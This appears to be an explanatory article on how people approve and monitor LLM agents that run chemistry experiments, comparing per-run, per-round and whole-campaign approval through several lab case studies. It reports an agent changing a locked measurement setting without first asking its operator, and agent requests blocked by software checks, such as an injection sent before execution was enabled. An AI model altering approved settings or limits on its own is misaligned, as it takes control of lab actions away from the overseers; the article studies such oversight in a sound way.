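# Approving Each Experiment or the Whole Campaign When AI Agents Optimize Reactions and Assays

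## What is there to approve when an agent runs experiments in a loop?

In a self-driving laboratory, software chooses an experiment, automated equipment carries it out, and the result feeds into the choice of the next one. King (2026), in *The Past and Future of AI Scientists*, traces the design to Eve, a robot that screened drug candidates in the 2010s, and defines such a laboratory as one that works "within a defined experimental domain". A person has to set the limits of that domain. Until recently, a specialist usually also had to write and maintain the program that chose experiments within it, which tended to keep a human near the decisions even when no one had planned it. Agents built on large language models now do much of that work. They can choose reaction or assay conditions, send them to the hardware, read the result and repeat the cycle through the night, so a laboratory has to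 decide explicitly what a human must approve and how often.

### One turn of the loop

Chemists divide the loop into four steps: design, make, test and analyze. In an imaginary reaction that uses a catalyst to join two molecules, three settings can vary: the temperature (40 to 100 °C), the concentration of the starting material (0.05 to 0.50 moles per litre) and the catalyst loading, the amount of catalyst relative to starting material (0.5 to 5 per cent). The aim is the highest yield, the share of the starting material that becomes the wanted product.

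In the design step, the software picks reaction conditions, say 70 °C, 0.20 moles per litre and 2 per cent catalyst. In the make step, pumps or a pipetting robot mix and heat the ingredients. In the test step, an instrument separates the mixture and records a peak for each substance. The analysis step converts the size of the product's peak into a yield, perhaps 41 per cent. The software then picks new conditions, perhaps 85 °C with everything else unchanged. Laboratories automated the make and test steps first. In most of them, going from analysis back to design still requires a human in every cycle. Liu, Isbrandt and colleagues (2026), in *Closing the Analyze-to-Design Gap*, handed that step to an agent in an oxidant-screening campaign in Toronto.

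One such pass is a run. Equipment that handles many vials at once does several runs together as a round, and the software receives all the results from one round before choosing the next. All the runs towards one objective make up a campaign. The search space is every combination of settings the software could choose, and the budget is the number of runs it may use. For instance, Cissé, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Can we automate scientific reasoning in closed-loop experiments using large language models?*, searched in simulation for mixtures that produce hydrogen under light, with a budget of 150 runs in 15 rounds of 10. Rounds can be far larger. *Highly parallel optimisation of chemical reactions through automation and machine intelligence* describes a campaign on plates of 96 reactions. A round can also be a single run, and Cissé and colleagues got their best results from a language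 model working alone with rounds of that size.

### What picks the next run

When runs are expensive, the usual method for the design step is Bayesian optimization. *Bayesian optimization for chemical reactions* (Desimpel, Dorbec and colleagues, 2026) explains it for working chemists. The procedure starts from a handful of runs spread across the search space, or from old data. A statistical model called the surrogate then estimates the yield at every untried setting and the uncertainty of each estimate. In chemistry the surrogate is nearly always a Gaussian process, which treats the yields at any group of settings as jointly normally distributed, typically with stronger correlations between closer settings. An acquisition function combines each estimate and its uncertainty into one score, and the program runs the setting with the highest score.

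A common score is μ(x) + κσ(x), where μ is the predicted yield at setting x, σ is the standard deviation of that prediction, and κ sets how much uncertainty counts. With κ = 2, a well-explored setting with a predicted yield of 62 per cent and a standard deviation of 3 scores 68, while a little-explored setting with a prediction of 50 and a standard deviation of 12 scores 74. The program therefore runs the little-explored setting next. It adds the result to the data, refits the surrogate, and repeats the cycle until the budget runs out, the yield passes a threshold or the remaining uncertainty falls below a chosen value.

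The program deliberately runs some conditions with a poor predicted yield, and a reviewer who doesn't know this may mistake them for a fault. The score also doesn't account for danger unless someone builds that in, as a variant called safe Bayesian optimization does.

Language models can take part in the design step in several ways. In the simplest, the model proposes the runs itself. *LLM sequential decision making under uncertainty in biochemical domains* (2026) tests models that choose each batch from a description of the task and all earlier results. Cissé and colleagues' program, BORA, switches between modes. It can leave the choice to the optimizer, let the language model pick among the optimizer's candidates, or, when progress stalls and uncertainty is high, let the language model propose new points. In *La Agente Óptima*, by Möller, Bai and colleagues (2026), the language model acts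 as a supervisor. The agent writes a program that runs the Bayesian loop and returns control to the agent only when something needs interpretation or revision. The agent sometimes picks a run directly, as it did when one campaign had time for only one more experiment.

The reasons a reviewer sees for each experiment differ between these arrangements. The optimizer in Óptima logs the score, prediction and uncertainty behind each suggestion, and a reviewer can check those numbers. A language model supplies a hypothesis in prose, which is easier to read but harder to check. Möller and colleagues cite an experiment by Gupta and colleagues in which shuffling the measured outcomes left an agent's performance essentially unchanged, which suggests that its choices came from prior training and depended little on the data. An agent's explanation therefore deserves some suspicion when it cites recent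 yields as the reason for its choice.

The word "method" on an approval form can also cover very different things. In ordinary Bayesian optimization, a person fixes the surrogate, scoring rule, search region and objectives, or the rules for changing them, before the first run. *Agentic Bayesian Optimization through Surrogate-Augmented Autoresearch* (Brunzema, Tiao and colleagues, 2026) lets an agent change any of these during the search, so approving the agentic version means approving a decision-maker rather than a known rule.

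Whichever arrangement a laboratory picks, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) advise in *Agentic AI for Self-Driving Laboratories in Soft Matter* that the language model should only make proposals, while separate tools check them and carry them out. Approval can take place between a proposal and its execution.

### A list and a box

Some variables, such as the solvent or catalyst, are choices from a list, while others, such as temperature and concentration, are ranges. A reviewer can read every option on a list if it is short enough, but not every value in a range. The plate that Liu and colleagues used held 28 wells, each with stated contents, and a chemist can check all 28 before signing. In a purely computational search for laser dyes, Möller and colleagues' agent had 462,672 possible molecules to search and began with 360 of them. A reviewer could read the 360 in an afternoon, but the full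 list is too long to read.

Dividing the three ranges in the imaginary reaction above into steps of 1 °C, 0.01 moles per litre and 0.1 per cent catalyst gives 61 × 46 × 46 = 129,076 combinations. A reviewer who spent ten seconds on each would need about 359 hours, or nine working weeks. The step sizes are arbitrary, and finer steps would give more combinations.

The reviewer of a box checks its limits and infers what happens inside them. This works well for a hazard that grows with temperature, concentration and catalyst. The worst case is the corner at 100 °C, 0.50 moles per litre and 5 per cent catalyst, and if that is acceptable, the rest of the box is too. The inference fails for problems that occur only away from the limits, such as a by-product that forms only at intermediate temperatures. Boxes also tend to include conditions that nobody can run. In Möller and colleagues' flow-chemistry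 campaign, the operator's table listed light intensity as any value from 0 to 100 per cent, but the reactor's lamp had five settings.

Most of the conditions in an approved space are never tested. *Combining Bayesian optimization and automation to simultaneously optimize reaction conditions and routes* (Schilter, Pacheco Gutierrez and colleagues, 2024) reports more than 80 per cent conversion for four starting materials in 23 experiments, about 0.2 per cent of the possible combinations. A person who approves a space like that approves roughly 500 conditions for each one the laboratory will run, without knowing which ones it will run.

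### From one command to a standing permission

The smallest thing a person can approve is a single instrument command, such as heating a block to 80 °C or injecting from position C3. The reviewer sees exactly what the machine will do next but almost nothing about why. Whether the command is harmless depends on facts it doesn't include, such as what somebody put in position C3. The flow-chemistry platform sensibly requires a technician on site to certify the vial layout before any chemistry starts. Coding agents raise the same problem. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) describes approval prompts that show a command without its effects, so approving a routine-looking line can authorize any code in the script it calls.

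A run is the smallest unit that a chemist would recognise as an experiment. A reviewer approving a run sees its full set of conditions alongside all the results so far. In the flow campaign, the agent wrote out its experimental request for the operator to inspect before it communicated with any hardware. The reviewer doesn't yet know the run's outcome or where the campaign is heading. A run can look reasonable by itself even when it is the fifteenth in a row to test the same narrow range of conditions.

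A reviewer who approves a whole round can see that kind of crowding, because the ten or 96 proposals appear side by side. But the reviewer cannot know how the first few results would have changed the rest. By the time the chemistry fails in well 1 of a 96-well plate, the other 95 wells already contain their reagents.

A reviewer who approves a campaign approves its limits: the objective, the allowed conditions, the method, the budget and the rules for stopping. The reviewer doesn't yet know which conditions will run, in what order, or what the results will show. In the closed-loop assay platform of *Automated navigation of condensate phase behavior with active machine learning*, humans only define the initial search space. Even the objective may not be fully defined at approval. Möller and colleagues' operator asked for greener conditions alongside yield, and the agent wrote the formula for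 "green" itself, penalising catalyst, reagents and light. They report that the formula was good, and close to what human operators had designed for earlier campaigns. But a reviewer who approves "green" as a goal without seeing the formula lets the agent define part of the objective.

A standing permission is wider still. The reviewer approves a category of work, such as any catalyst screen in approved solvents, including campaigns nobody has thought of yet. Consumer software already offers this kind of permission. Anthropic's *Trustworthy agents in practice* describes settings that always allow a type of action, always block it, or ask each time. Wang, Li and Tian (2026), in *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent–Human Interaction Problem*, reviewed 21 agent products and found that clicks on "always allow" keep widening what an agent may do, with no principled mechanism for narrowing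 it again.

A laboratory can use different levels of approval for different actions. *PegasusAI Studio* (2026), a system for computational workflows, lets its agent freely read logs and edit files in the user's project but requires confirmation for every workflow submission. A chemistry group could similarly give standing permission to reanalyse old data, approve ordinary runs one campaign at a time, and require a signature for each run that involves a toxic gas.

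### Approval, monitoring and audit

People use the word "oversight" for approval, monitoring and auditing. Approval comes before an action and can prevent it. Monitoring happens during the work and can stop any steps that remain. An audit comes afterwards, so it cannot recover the reagents already used, but it can change what people believe about the results and what they permit next time.

*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes software that handles an agent's actions in three ways, depending on their risk. Routine actions go ahead and are logged for audit. Moderately risky ones trigger a notice and give the user a short window, perhaps 30 seconds, to cancel. Risky or irreversible ones wait for approval. MDDI's *Singapore Launches New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026) describes Singapore's government as the first to issue a comprehensive guide for deploying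 agents. A summary of the framework by the law firm Mayer Brown (2026) also lists approval checkpoints, real-time monitoring and regular audits separately. In a laboratory, a cancellation window helps with some steps more than others, because a 15-minute measurement leaves time to intervene but a reagent can't be removed once it is in the vial.

Prior approval cannot resolve some problems. The first run of the flow campaign returned a yield of exactly zero, with the analysis marked as passing. That could have meant that there was no product or that the software had missed its peak, and reviewing the experiment beforehand could not have settled which. The operator prompted the agent to recheck the raw spectrum, and it found only baseline where the product's peak should have been, which supported a true zero. The campaign continued during this check.

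Experienced users of a coding agent approve fewer actions individually and interrupt more often. Resilient Cyber's *The human in the loop illusion* reports that, in Anthropic's study of people using its coding agent, Claude Code, newcomers let the agent run with full automatic approval in roughly 20 per cent of sessions and veterans in over 40 per cent. Interruptions rose with experience from about 5 to about 9 per cent of turns. This approach is reasonable when a programmer can restore yesterday's version of a file, but less so when the agent's action uses up the sample.

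*Autonomous ‘self-driving’ laboratories* defines five levels of autonomy by which parts of the scientific method a machine can carry out. Scales like this do not settle what a person should approve, because a machine near the top can still wait for a signature before each run.

### What a later decision costs

Approving a campaign in smaller parts gives the reviewer more information for later decisions but requires more approvals. In a campaign like that of Cissé and colleagues, with 150 runs in rounds of ten, a person signs once for the whole campaign, 15 times if approving each round, or 150 times if approving each run. Approval of the whole campaign comes before there are any results. By the tenth round, a reviewer has 90 results, some idea of how the instrument behaves, and ten specific proposals to judge.

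Requiring approval for each experiment can cause delay and make users less attentive. Cissé and colleagues point out that where robots work around the clock, waiting for human input can become the slowest step. According to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), both Perplexity and Anthropic told a US government consultation that users who grow used to confirmation prompts start to approve without looking, so the extra information no longer helps. In response, Anthropic lets Claude Code users approve a whole plan at the start and interrupt later if needed. This spares them dozens of prompts, but they have to make the main decision when they have the least evidence.

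## How does one approval for a whole campaign work in practice?

Liu and colleagues' oxidant screen tried whole-plan approval on a working instrument in a Toronto laboratory. A researcher approved a set of measurements once, and the agent then chose them one at a time. The reaction joins two molecules of p-toluidine, a simple aromatic amine, into a dye, and it needs an oxidant. The agent proposed a plate comparing six oxidant systems at four loadings each, from 0.5 to 4 molecules of oxidant per molecule of p-toluidine, plus four control wells, for a total of 28. People pipetted the reagents by hand, shook the plate for 16 hours, stopped the reactions and filtered every well. The agent's campaign began only after they had loaded the plate into a liquid chromatography–mass spectrometry instrument, which separates a mixture and weighs the molecules in each part.

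### From the plate to the signature

A researcher must register the plate before the agent can measure anything. The researcher picks the layout and the tray, marks how many wells hold sample, and corrects what the agent has filled in about their contents. Registration creates one record per well, and the system won't run a well without one, so the agent can choose only from the registered wells.

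The agent then asks to start a campaign, and an approval card appears in the chat. The card lists the candidate wells, the objective, the measurement method, the injection volume and the maximum number of injections. Software has already checked the method against the instrument's requirements, so nobody approves a method that the instrument would reject. The researcher clicks Approve or Deny. A denied plan remains saved as a draft, which the agent can revise and resubmit.

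Software can enforce some items on the card better than others. It can check whether a well is on the list and whether the injection count is below the maximum. The method stays locked for the whole campaign because peak sizes from two different methods can't be compared. The objective, however, is prose that the agent drafts from the operator's chat message, and none of the checks compares a submission with it. A reviewer should probably read that line most carefully, since it paraphrases their own request and no later check will catch a mistake in it.

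Approval sets what the agent may do, but the agent can act on its own only while a separate switch, labelled "Agent execution", is on. A researcher can turn the switch off at any time, and this takes effect before the agent next changes anything. The switch also applies to registering a plate and sending a single injection, neither of which requires a campaign. When it is off, the agent can still fill in the injection form for a person to send.

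### Between the signature and the end

Once the campaign is running, the agent reads the objective, the results so far and the remaining budget, and picks a well. Software on the laboratory's server checks that the campaign is active, that the well is on the list and not already waiting, that some budget remains and that the method matches the approved one. A second program, on the computer attached to the instrument, checks that the instrument is free and that its queue has room. When a measurement finishes, a third program files the data and posts a message that prompts the agent to analyse the result and continue. No person takes part in this cycle. The checks read the limits from a stored record, so the limits still apply if the agent loses track of them.

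A researcher can interrupt the agent with either of two controls. "Stop" cancels whatever the agent is doing in its current turn. The stronger emergency stop revokes permission to execute, refuses all new submissions and holds back the wake-up messages until a person releases it. Neither control interrupts an injection that the instrument has already begun. That hardly matters for a measurement with a seven-minute separation, but it would matter more for an overheating reaction.

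The researchers extended the physical campaign to every well on the plate, and the agent made 465 tool calls (requests to a piece of software) in the main chat room. For 8 hours 27 minutes, no researcher sent a message, and the agent submitted 13 wells, about one every 39 minutes. Under per-run approval, somebody would have had to answer 13 prompts spread over those hours, or the instrument would have sat idle.

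The agent picked potassium permanganate at the highest loading as the best condition, and conventional peak-measuring software confirmed the choice. A later calibration put the yield at about 30 per cent. The software could not rank three of the other oxidants because their results were too close, so the order in the middle of the table is less reliable than the top result.

The software refused or deferred 12 of the agent's requests. Three were exact repeats of an earlier call, and three named a well that was already in the queue. Two clashed with another session using the instrument, and one arrived when the queue was full. One was a direct injection the agent tried to send before a researcher had turned on the execution switch. After that refusal, the agent posted the request in the project room for the researcher to review. The last two were attempts to start a campaign on an experiment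 that already had one.

Most of these refusals only coordinated the work, saving instrument time and preventing confusion, and a human reviewer would have struggled to spot a duplicate in the queue. The attempts to start a second campaign come closest to a question of authority, because success would have put two sets of limits on one experiment. But the agent never submitted an unapproved method or exceeded its budget, so the checks on those limits never led to a refusal. The physical campaign is good evidence that the agent stayed within its limits, but weaker evidence of what would happen if it tried to exceed them.

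The last refusal came after the researchers exported the log that gives the count of 12. Two wells had produced no usable data, and a researcher asked the agent to queue both again. The agent resubmitted one, but the instrument's own service refused it because someone was operating the machine directly through the manufacturer's software. The log shows no further injection of the other, so neither well had usable data when the campaign ended.

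### The budget changed after the signature

The approved budget was 20 injections, but it rose to 30 about 20 minutes after approval. The interface had no way to amend an approved campaign, so the change went directly into the campaign record and bypassed the approval card. Liu and colleagues report this as a limitation.

Nothing suggests that the change did any harm, but it exposes a weakness in the design, because the checks enforce whatever number the record holds. After the edit, they would have allowed a 21st injection even though no one had signed a card permitting it. The agent had no permission to change its own limits, which is the most important protection here, but the arrangement still relied on people with access to the record to use it carefully. The need for a change arose within the first half hour of the first physical campaign, which suggests that laboratories should expect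 amendments as a normal part of campaign approval.

A larger budget might also have changed how the agent searched. To test its choices under different budgets, the team replaced the instrument with a simulator that returned the stored data file for any well the agent picked. The agent, its tools and the submission checks stayed the same. The team planned three campaigns at each of nine budgets but, to save money, ran only one each at 20 and 28 injections, for a total of 23. A campaign succeeded if the agent named the permanganate well as the best.

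| Budget (injections) | Campaigns | Found the best well | Chance that a random choice includes it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 0 | 4% |
| 2 | 3 | 0 | 7% |
| 4 | 3 | 2 | 14% |
| 8 | 3 | 3 | 29% |
| 12 | 3 | 3 | 43% |
| 16 | 3 | 3 | 57% |
| 20 | 1 | 1 | 71% |
| 24 | 3 | 3 | 86% |
| 28 | 1 | 1 | 100% |

The successes at the bottom of the table are weak evidence that the agent chose well, since an agent allowed 24 injections on a 28-well plate would usually find the best well by luck. The row for eight injections is more informative, because random choice would succeed in all three campaigns only about one time in 43. Random choice is a weak baseline, though. A fixed schedule or Bayesian optimization could also have used the plate's regular layout, and the team didn't compare the agent with either. All 23 campaigns used the same plate and the same language model, Claude Opus 5.

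Under tight budgets, the agent typically measured the best well at about its seventh injection, compared with an average of 14.5 for a random order. With all 28 injections allowed, it worked through the plate in sequence and didn't reach the best well, the 20th in reading order, until its 21st injection. The prompt for these campaigns told the agent to minimise injections and to skip wells whose outcome was already clear. In this one campaign, at least, the generous budget seems to have influenced the agent more than the instruction did.

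Liu and colleagues ask for repeats because a single campaign can't establish a pattern. If the effect is real, the budget on an approval card limits what the campaign can consume and also affects whether the agent looks for the best result or covers the whole plate. They recommend that a human expert set the budget deliberately and that the objective state which of the two is wanted. In the physical campaign, the budget rose from 20, which was below the size of the plate, to 30, which was above it. On this evidence, an amendment that seemed only to allow more measurements could have changed the order in which the agent measured the wells.

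The stakes in Toronto were low, which limits how far the case generalizes. The reactions were over before the agent chose anything. Each injection normally took 0.2 microlitres from a well that held more than a millilitre, so a bad choice wasted some instrument time and almost no sample. The checks controlled which requests reached the instrument but did not consider whether an experiment was hazardous. Nobody pressed either stop control during the physical campaign, or tested a case in which a bad result pauses the work and a person decides whether to resume.

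### When the agent's choices start reactions

In the flow-chemistry campaign in *La Agente Óptima*, by Müller and colleagues, each choice the agent made was tested by mixing fresh reagents, a step the Toronto screen left out. The campaign ran on RoboChem-Flex, a low-cost robot that pushes small slugs of liquid through a lamp-lit reactor. Other groups can build one because the code, device firmware and 3D-printing files are openly available, according to the University of Amsterdam's *RoboChem Flex* (2026). The reaction uses light and a catalyst to attach a trifluoromethyl group (a carbon atom carrying three fluorines) to the starting material. The agent could vary seven settings, including which of five catalysts to use, the amount of each reagent, the light and the time spent in the reactor.

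A control service called RoBridge handles the technician's sign-off on the vials. The agent fills in a structured form listing the chemicals, stock solutions and vial positions it requests. Software rejects obvious errors, such as two vials in one slot or a chemical registry number with a wrong check digit. If the form passes, a window opens on the computer beside the robot. A technician logs in with a name and PIN, corrects the table until it matches what is physically in the machine, and signs. RoBridge won't start any chemistry until the technician signs. The window has no network connection, so neither the agent nor a remote operator can sign for the technician.

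RoBridge then checks each run against the hardware's limits. It accepts only one campaign at a time and refuses values outside the permitted ranges. It records every change of state in a log with chained entries, so a later edit to any line is detectable. If the robot runs short of a vial, the campaign pauses, the same window reopens for the technician, and the work resumes after the correction.

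The objective, the number of runs and the stopping rules were in a Python program, not in RoBridge. The agent had a sub-agent, a second language model working under it, write the program. The operator approved them in a chat message telling the agent to go ahead with the six starting runs and 14 optimized runs it had proposed. The agent on RoboChem-Flex could have the program rewritten, and did so on the first day, whereas the agent in Toronto couldn't change the equivalent limits.

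The operator had told the agent to keep the measurement settings exactly as written in a file. The first run failed because the nuclear magnetic resonance (NMR) instrument, which measures the yield, rejected an acquisition time of 1.64 seconds. The agent's monitoring program had already queued a second run with the same setting, a kind of repeat that one of the Toronto checks blocks. The agent stopped the campaign and had the setting changed to 1.6 seconds without first asking the operator. It recorded the change and told the operator about it.

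The change was also wrong. The operator noticed that the request had left out the measurement protocol, so the instrument had used a default instead of the fluorine measurement the chemistry needed. The value 1.64 was valid for the fluorine protocol, so the operator told the agent that it had overcorrected and had it restore the number. A locked method like Toronto's would have blocked the agent's edit, but it would also have preserved the original omission. The protocol was also missing from the sample request that the agent had written for human inspection before the campaign, and omissions are harder for a reviewer to spot than wrong values.

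The operator also asked that a supervising program automatically halt the campaign after five consecutive analyses with a zero yield or no product peak, since such a streak would suggest a broken instrument more than bad chemistry. If the robot marked an analysis as failed, the program withheld the result from the optimizer and paused the campaign.

### What the campaign achieved

The final record contains 23 valid runs. The best yield was 30.0 per cent among the six starting runs and 58.8 per cent over the whole campaign. Müller and colleagues compare this with an earlier campaign on the same reaction and robot, in which a person chose the search space and the starting runs, decided when to stop and supervised throughout. That campaign reached 70.9 per cent in 50 runs. Its best yield was already 63.9 per cent after 18 runs, when its consumables had cost as much as those for the agent's whole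 campaign.

The agent's campaign used reagents more efficiently. Its highest-yielding conditions turned 19.6 per cent of the mass of the reactants into product, against 15.3 per cent for the best human-directed conditions. Only two of its 23 runs gave no product, against 27 of 50 in the human-directed campaign. The two campaigns differed in search space, starting runs and length, and a single comparison can't show which approach searches better. The comparison is even weaker evidence about approval, because the human-directed campaign also used Bayesian optimization and nobody varied how often a person had to sign off.

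The reported cost saving of 13 per cent is uncertain. The agent's campaign cost €202.58, including about €101 for the language models, and the human-directed one cost €232.51. But the agent's total covers only the 23 runs in the final record. The paper counts seven more runs that the agent submitted but that are not in that record, and the published conversation suggests there were at least ten. At the average of €4.26 a run for consumables, seven runs would add about €30, roughly the whole saving. The human-directed total may also leave out failed runs, so either campaign could have been cheaper. Neither total includes the operator's time, which nobody measured.

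### Sixty-nine messages

The campaign probably took a fair amount of the operator's time. Over 5 days and 8 hours, the operator sent the agent 69 messages, 29 in the first session and 40 in the second, or three for every valid run. An operator who only approved each run would have sent fewer.

The published conversation reproduces 34 of the 69. Nine of those started or restarted runs. Three changed the measurement settings, the objective or the retry rule without starting anything, and one told the agent to stop monitoring. The other 21 asked for plans, explanations, data files or graphs. For example, the operator asked how the agent was weighing yield against greenness, and whether a failure came from the robot or from the agent's own program.

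The operator therefore approved the work in blocks and had to make a new decision whenever a block ended or broke down. The blocks were shaped more by events than by a plan, unlike in the same study's contact-angle campaign, where the operator asked from the start for small approved steps. After 20 valid results, the operator dropped the greenness goal and asked for yield alone. The next run gave the campaign's best result, using about 50% more catalyst than the previous best. The original approval for a mixed objective had allowed those conditions but steered the search away from them.

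Close contact didn't always make the campaign stricter. One set of conditions failed the NMR quality check twice because the product's peak was too broad. The agent advised against a third attempt, arguing that repeating a run until it passed would weaken the measurement policy. The operator asked for one anyway, and it passed comfortably, giving 45 per cent where the failed attempts had suggested about 26. The operator may well have been right, but a rule protects less than its wording suggests if a person relaxes it after seeing the result.

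Much depended on these later decisions during the busiest stretch of the campaign. At about 9:40 one evening, the operator asked how many runs would fit in before 8:30 the next morning, and settled on eight. The first produced the 58.8 per cent yield. In the second, the analysis crashed with an error that the retry rule didn't cover, so the program paused. When work restarted, about 12 hours after the launch, one of the eight planned runs had given a valid result.

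When the campaign restarted, the operator told the agent to treat the crash as another random NMR fault and retry. The retry passed, with a yield of 54.5 per cent. The next four results were 0, 0, 45.8 and 0 per cent, and then a run failed before it reached the analysis. The brake set for five bad analyses in a row never engaged, because there were never more than two zeros in a row. The technician then prepared the robot again and advised discarding everything from the crashed run onward. That removed seven runs, five of which the optimizer had already accepted as valid data. The log records no cause, although the label on the robot's next campaign mentions fresh, refilled stocks. The campaign had paused overnight at the first of the seven runs, and the operator's wider retry rule had let it continue through the other six.

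## What does approving every run catch, and what does it cost?

Under per-run approval, a person would have looked at each of those last six runs before RoboChem-Flex mixed any reagents. A reviewer who saw two zero yields in a row could have asked the technician to check the robot before allowing another run. This chance to intervene is the main argument for approving every run. A refusal at that point takes a few minutes and uses no material. The reviewer may also know things that no instrument records, for example that a stock solution looked cloudy that morning.

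The value of approving every run depends on whether reviewers can recognise a bad run from its proposal, and whether they still read the fiftieth proposal closely.

### Mistakes in a catalyst search

*Large language models do not replace chemists in a closed-loop catalysis experiment* (Yeow, Xiao and colleagues, July 2026) compared a language model with four researchers at the University of Liverpool in searching for a mixture that produces as much hydrogen as possible under artificial sunlight. The model and the researchers could choose from 13 liquids and 12 powders, with at most ten ingredients in any one vial. A mobile robot carried the vials between stations in rounds of 16.

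GPT-5.1 chose the mixtures for the first 23 rounds. The researchers then chose the mixtures for ten more rounds, 160 in total, in a copy of the campaign. The model also continued from the same 23 rounds twice, in separate campaigns, each with the same budget as the researchers. In the first, the researchers also had it repeat the last four rounds with a new prompt.

A small program put each new round of the model's choices in the robot's queue without anyone having to approve them. The study therefore didn't test per-run approval, but the researchers went through the model's reasoning and logged its mistakes, which gives some idea of what a reviewer would have had to catch.

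After its data-analysis tool failed, the model proposed a 13th round identical to the 12th, and the robot made the same 16 mixtures again. Anyone comparing the two lists would have noticed the mistake. Software could have detected it too, but a simple ban on duplicates would also have blocked the repeats that the researchers had told the model to include to measure noise.

A mistake about platinum was much harder to spot. Before the first run, the model counted the whole mass of a dissolved platinum salt as platinum, though platinum makes up only about 40 per cent of it. Every mixture therefore held less platinum than the model had calculated. A reviewer reading "0.5 mL of platinum stock" would have seen nothing odd, since the error was in the arithmetic behind the recipe. When the researchers restarted the model 20 times from the beginning, it attempted this calculation in about a third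 of the restarts and often made the same mistake. The three mixtures the researchers retested in their own last round used three to four times as much platinum stock as the model's best mixture from its first 20 rounds.

The model also reverted to an outdated finding. After round 20, the researchers cut the illumination time from 60 minutes to 15. The best mixture the model had found at the shorter time used 1.25 mL of platinum stock, but its summary of round 29 went back to 0.5 mL, the best amount under the old conditions. This affected every remaining round. In the repeat with a new prompt, the same error recurred in round 30 and again in round 33, where it affected all 16 mixtures. Each of these recipes was allowed, and similar ones had worked well before, so a reviewer checking them one at a time would probably have approved them. In round 30, the recipes didn't match the model's stated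 reasons, but a reviewer would have had to read both to notice.

The researchers caught one problem that the model could not detect. The instrument that measured hydrogen saturated when a vial produced too much, which showed as a split peak in the raw trace. The model received only the size of each peak, and a reviewer with the same data would have missed the problem too. The researchers shortened the illumination time because they saw the split peaks, but they made the change after the 20th round. The first visible split was in sample 142, which falls in the ninth round if the samples were numbered in order.

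What ends up in the vial can also differ from the approved recipe. Yeow and colleagues compared the planned and dispensed amounts across 912 experiments. The liquids were almost always accurate, but 28 per cent of the powder doses were wrong by at least 0.2 mg. That is a full step on the scale of allowed amounts, so those vials in effect held a different recipe from the one planned.

In the model's second campaign, people monitored each round and restarted it when the model's analysis failed. They had to step in for four of the ten rounds, including the last three. This was the closest the study came to round-by-round oversight. Afterwards, the researchers made the best mixture from each campaign 15 more times.

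| Who chose the last 160 mixtures | Different mixtures tried | Hydrogen from the best mixture, µmol per hour | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four researchers | 88 | 126 | 8 |
| Model, with the last four rounds repeated | 75 | 117 | 17 |
| Model, with people restarting failed rounds | 64 | 103 | 15 |

The researchers' lead over the model's first campaign is about 1.9 standard errors, so it may be partly chance. Their lead over its second campaign is much clearer. But each campaign was run only once, and the model's choices vary between attempts, so the table can't show that monitoring made the result worse.

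The comparison suggests a limit to what approval can do. The people watching the second campaign could restart a failed round, but the ideas still came from the model, which tried the fewest different mixtures of the three. The researchers did best when they designed the experiments. A reviewer who can only accept or refuse runs can remove some bad ones but can't add good ones the agent never thought of.

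### The hours behind 160 experiments

The researchers logged 34.65 person-hours reading data, discussing hypotheses and choosing mixtures for 160 experiments, or 13 minutes per experiment. Möller and colleagues put the model's reasoning time for the same number of experiments at about one hour.

That figure is only a rough guide to how long approval takes, because the researchers were designing experiments, which takes longer than checking someone else's. It may also understate the design time. It is the sum of the entries in the log, many of which list two, three or four people. If the entries record elapsed time rather than time already multiplied by the number of people, the true total is about 87 person-hours.

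One entry in the log looks more like approval. On 26 March, all four researchers spent two hours reviewing the rounds they had drawn up from their hypotheses. If they covered all six rounds planned at that stage, they spent an average of 75 seconds on each of the 96 mixtures. But they had already spent days discussing the ideas behind the rounds, and a reviewer seeing an agent's proposal for the first time would need longer. Reviewing a campaign of 150 runs would take about three hours at 75 seconds each, and more than 32 hours at 13 minutes each.

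According to the log, these experts also made decisions in blocks rather than one run at a time. Before running their first mixture, they spent 18 hours planning the first six rounds, which made up 60 per cent of their budget. They looked at results as they came in, but they wrote no new hypotheses until the seventh round, after which they wrote new ones for every round. People who can choose how often to decide may well prefer one large block at first and smaller ones later.

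Language models seem to work best in much smaller rounds. In Cissé and colleagues' tests of five models on two benchmark problems, the best results from a model working alone came with one run per round, probably because each choice could use the result of the one before. Such small rounds are awkward for a laboratory that wants a person to approve each one. With rounds of 16, the Liverpool budget of 160 mixtures needs ten review sessions, and the reviewer can compare 16 proposals side by side. With rounds of one, it needs 160 separate decisions, each of which interrupts the reviewer's other work.

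The benchmarks didn't account for waiting, approvals or unused batch places. Simulated experiments return results at once and need no approval, whereas running one vial per round in Liverpool would have left 15 of the 16 places in each batch empty. A laboratory might sensibly accept a somewhat worse search in return for fewer, better-informed decisions.

### Small approved steps in the contact-angle campaign

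Möller and colleagues ran their contact-angle campaign on RAISE, equipment that mixes liquids and measures the angle at which a droplet's edge meets a surface. A smaller angle means the liquid spreads more. The operator wanted a mixture of ethanol and sodium dodecyl sulfate (SDS), a detergent, with a contact angle within 1° of 65°. The agent was to work in small steps and get explicit approval for each one.

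These steps were larger than single runs. The campaign included 27 attempted measurements in 2 hours 38 minutes, and the operator sent 11 messages. In the last stage, the agent's program could carry out five measurements each time it was started. The operator separately approved changes to the search space and to how the program handled failures.

One of those changes fixed a fault that had been in the program from the start. Whenever an attempt failed, the program recorded an angle of 180°, the value for a droplet that doesn't wet the surface at all. The first failure was a mixture with 60 per cent ethanol, which the equipment couldn't make because its stock solutions allowed only about 50 per cent. The optimizer treated the 180° as a real and very poor result for a mixture rich in ethanol. Its next eight suggestions all contained less than 20 per cent ethanol, but the best mixtures in the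 campaign had more than 30 per cent.

The operator agreed to lower the ceiling to 50 per cent, and the agent started a new campaign with the valid results. Two more attempts then failed, both at 30 to 36 per cent ethanol, close to the best results so far. Both mixtures were fine, but the light behind the droplet had shifted slightly, and the software could no longer trace the droplet's outline. The program recorded 180° for both, a value that would steer the optimizer away from the most promising region it had found.

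When the agent reviewed the results, it recognised that a failed measurement should count as missing data rather than a bad outcome. It proposed retrying a failed mixture up to twice and leaving the result blank if it still failed. The operator approved, and the last five measurements chosen by the optimizer all succeeded. The final experiment, which the agent picked itself, reached 67.8°, still outside the target.

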